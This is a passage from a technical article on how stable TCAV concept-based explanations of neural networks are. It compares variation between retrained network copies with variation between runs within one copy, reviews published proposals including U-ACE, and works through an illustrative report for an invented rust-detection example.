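The disagreement between layers also changes with the network seed. With seed 42, irregular timing and ectopic beats are positive at block 2, negative at block 3 and positive again at block 4, and rhythm change goes from positive to negative. With seed 7, every concept has the same sign at all three blocks, so an analyst who had trained only that network would have reported perfect agreement between layers. Nicolson and colleagues measured layer consistency on one trained network per dataset, so their mean of 0.868 for ResNet-50 might differ noticeably in another trained copy.

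Both scores can be correct despite a reversal, since two copies can solve the same task in different ways. The control may also contribute to the reversal. Among windows without atrial fibrillation, the irregular ones probably come from other disturbances, such as frequent ectopic beats, which the network has to learn not to label as atrial fibrillation. A CAV built from these windows could lower the atrial-fibrillation output in a network that separates such disturbances from atrial fibrillation well. The control can't be the whole explanation, because the reference network had a negative sign at block 3 even without it.

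One could separate these possibilities by editing electrocardiograms to make the beats less regular, then checking whether the output rises in all five networks. If it did, the reversals would probably come from the CAVs. Jennah and colleagues didn't run this test. They compared the concepts with two methods that score parts of the input, but they note that this comparison answers a different question.

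Block 4 also needs caution, because only average pooling and the classification head follow it. If the head is a single linear layer, each CAV there gets a score of exactly 0 or 1.

The study covers one small architecture, one dataset and five seeds. It appeared in a minor journal and contains the two slips described above. It also calls the third concept both "proximity" and "distance" to a rhythm change, so a reader can't tell which direction a plus sign indicates. The study is good evidence that signs can reverse after retraining but weak evidence of how often, as its authors acknowledge.

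The bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues adds little here because only the final classifier differed between its three network seeds and they did not report the variation between seeds separately.

### Why more redraws can't replace retraining

Comparisons between trained copies have to use scores, because the vectors belong to different spaces. Suppose two copies of a two-unit layer are identical except that the units have swapped places. The CAV (0.8, 0.6) in one copy becomes (0.6, 0.8) in the other, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.96. The entries of every gradient swap too, so the sensitivities and the TCAV score stay the same. Real copies differ by far more than a swap, so the angle between their CAVs has no useful meaning.

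Let σ_net be the standard deviation of the score between trained copies, and σ_draw the standard deviation between runs within one copy. The variance of a multi-run score from one copy is

σ²_net + σ²_draw / s,

where s is the number of runs. The average over K copies with s runs each has this variance divided by K. The published table of Jennah and colleagues gives only signs and significance for each copy, so it provides no estimate of σ_net. For illustration, take σ_net = 0.15 and σ_draw = 0.10.

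| Trained copies, K | Runs per copy, s | Vectors trained | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.153 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.067 |

Going from 10 to 200 runs on one copy lowers the standard deviation from 0.153 to 0.150, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.15. Spreading the original ten runs over five copies halves the standard deviation.

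The usual error bars don't show this because they describe a single copy. The standard deviation of the runs, 0.10 here, measures how far one run typically lies from the average, and it doesn't shrink with more runs. The standard error measures how precisely the runs determine their average. It equals the standard deviation divided by √s, so it is 0.032 for 10 runs and 0.007 for 200. A score printed as 0.62 ± 0.007 looks stable, although single runs differ from the average by about 0.10 and other copies by about 0.15. Authors should therefore state which of the two they report, as Jennah and colleagues do.

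The standard error shrinks as runs are added, so with many runs almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, then with 200 concept runs and 200 null runs the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/200) = 0.01, and a difference of 0.02 from the null score is significant at the 0.05 level.

Suppose a concept has no consistent effect, so its average score over all possible copies equals the null score, but single copies scatter around that score with a standard deviation of 0.15. About 90% of copies would give a significant result, half positive and half negative. With 10 runs of each kind, about 55% would. In the heart-rhythm table, 39 of the 45 results (87%) are significant, which is close to the 90% in this example.

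For a claim about the training recipe, each trained copy should count as one observation. The analyst averages the scores within each copy and tests the K averages against the null scores of the same copies. Treating five copies with 200 runs each as 1,000 independent observations would bring the problem back. Agreement on the sign is fairly weak evidence when there are few copies. If signs were coin tosses, five copies would all agree one time in 16 and six copies one time in 32, so unanimous signs need at least six copies to pass a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

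### What the published proposals leave out

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend difference of means with a large N for stable vectors, and several runs with a modest N for stable scores. They advise recalibrating these budgets for each new architecture, layer or implementation. Their fitted curves for ResNet-50 show how much the layer matters. With difference of means, keeping CAV variability to at most 0.05 takes about 186 random examples per run at the second stage and about 83 at the third. For vectors of length 1, that limit means an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between runs. With logistic regression at the second stage, no number of random examples is enough, because the fitted curve levels off at 0.100. Publishing such a curve for each layer would show that the vectors have settled, but not that they represent the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau also say that stability alone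 doesn't determine which estimator works best in later use.

Schnoor and colleagues estimate a covariance from one CAV, which gives an uncertainty for every picture. They treat the network as fixed, so this uncertainty can't include σ_net. An analyst would still have to repeat the calculation in several trained copies of the network, whichever side is right about dividing the budget.

Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, and also checking the similarity between related concepts and the CAV's dependence on position. To show why similarity matters, they trained a network on a version of their synthetic dataset in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" then had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", even though colour isn't part of the class definition. The network probably didn't rely on colour, because it misclassified none of the 2,374 test images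 with striped triangles. The CAV for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle". New random examples wouldn't remove this similarity, because the network learned it. A table of average cosine similarities between the tested concepts would show readers the problem.

A different approach gives up the TCAV score altogether. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, describe a method called U-ACE, which attaches an error interval to each concept before estimating its importance. The user names a concept in words, such as "wing". A separate model that represents images and text in the same space, such as CLIP, gives the angle θ between an image and that word. A second angle, α, measures how poorly the layer under study can reproduce CLIP's scores for the concept. The image's concept value then lies between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ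 − α), an interval with

midpoint cos θ cos α and half-width sin θ sin α.

For θ = 70°, a concept that the layer encodes fairly well (α = 20°) gets a value of 0.32 ± 0.32, and one that it encodes badly (α = 60°) gets 0.17 ± 0.81. U-ACE then fits a linear regression from the concept values to the class's logit, with a prior that keeps the weights of uncertain concepts near zero. This gives each concept an importance weight with a probability distribution around it.

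Piratla and colleagues show why the prior helps. Suppose only one direction, u, affects the output, and two concept vectors are 2% and 1% u, with the rest from another direction, v. Both concepts are nearly irrelevant, yet an ordinary regression reproduces the output exactly by giving them weights of 99 and −98. U-ACE gives both concepts weights close to zero.

The intervals account for concepts that are missing from the data, ambiguous or poorly encoded. However, they describe only one trained network, and a retrained copy could encode the concept equally well but use it in the opposite way. The method also depends on CLIP recognising the concept from its name, which is less likely for specialised features such as irregular vascular structures.

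| Proposal | What it adds to a report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | Scores at several layers, null scores, checks on related concepts and position | Variation between trained copies and between sets of concept examples |
| Wenkmann and Garreau | Variability as a function of N and s, for each layer and model | Variation between trained copies, accuracy of the vector |
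| Schnoor and colleagues | Noise in each input's sensitivity, from one CAV | Variation between trained copies, disagreement between layers |
| Piratla and colleagues | Error intervals for concept values and importance weights | Variation between trained copies, a TCAV score |

### A complete report for an invented concept

Suppose an engineering team trains ResNet-50 to sort photographs of bridges into "sound" and "needs repair", and wants to know whether networks trained this way respond to rust. All the figures below are invented. Before computing any scores, the team writes down its plan:

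- Layers: layer3.0, layer3.3, layer4.0 and layer4.1. It omits layer4.2 because only linear steps follow it.
- Vectors: difference of means, with n = 60 rust pictures and N = 300 random examples per run.
- Repeats: s = 20 runs at each layer in each of six copies with different network seeds. Every run resamples the rust pictures and draws new random examples.
- Baseline: 20 null runs per layer and copy, with 60 random pictures in place of the rust pictures.
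- Test: a comparison with the null runs at the 0.05 level, corrected for 24 tests (four layers in six copies).

The team scores 200 held-out "needs repair" photographs. The null runs scatter about as much as the concept runs.

| Layer | Average score in each copy | Mean | SD between copies | SD between runs | Null score | Copies above / below / unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer3.0 | 0.58, 0.44, 0.63, 0.49, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 / 1 / 4 |
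| layer3.3 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.78, 0.52, 0.69, 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| layer4.0 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.90, 0.77, 0.84, 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| layer4.1 | 0.88, 0.35, 0.91, 0.83, 0.39, 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

The means at layer3.3 and layer4.1 are almost the same, 0.66 and 0.69, but two copies are clearly below the null score at layer4.1 and none are at layer3.3. At layer4.1, the spread between copies is also three times the spread between runs.

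The team can also estimate where a seventh copy's score would fall. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% range is the mean plus or minus t × SD × √(1 + 1/K), with t = 2.57 for K = 6 copies. The range is 0.70 to 0.96 at layer4.0. At layer3.3 it is 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the null score, and at layer4.1 it covers every possible score. Six copies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times that estimate.

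The data support this sentence: "In all six ResNet-50 networks that we trained on our bridge photographs, moving the activations at layer4.0 towards rust raised the 'needs repair' output for most photographs of that class (mean score 0.83, range 0.77 to 0.90, null score 0.51)." The study should add that the direction of the effect differed between networks at layer4.1. The claim "ResNet-50 relies on rust" is too broad, because the result doesn't hold at every layer and the team tested one dataset.

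The plan takes 480 concept vectors, 480 null vectors and six trained networks. The vectors need little compute compared with training. There are 13,260 concept and random pictures in total, and one pass of each through a network records all four layers, so six networks need about 80,000 passes. Training a single copy of the network 30 times through a set of 20,000 photographs would take 600,000 passes, each with an additional backward step. A team that has to save money should cut runs before copies, although this won't save much, because using 5 runs per copy instead of 20 raises the standard error of the layer4.0 mean only from 0.019 to 0.021.

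A team that can study only one network needs 160 vectors and can make claims about that network alone. If it studied the first copy, the scores would rise steadily from 0.58 at layer3.0 to 0.88 at layer4.1. Its highest score would come from layer4.1, where two of the six copies give the opposite result.
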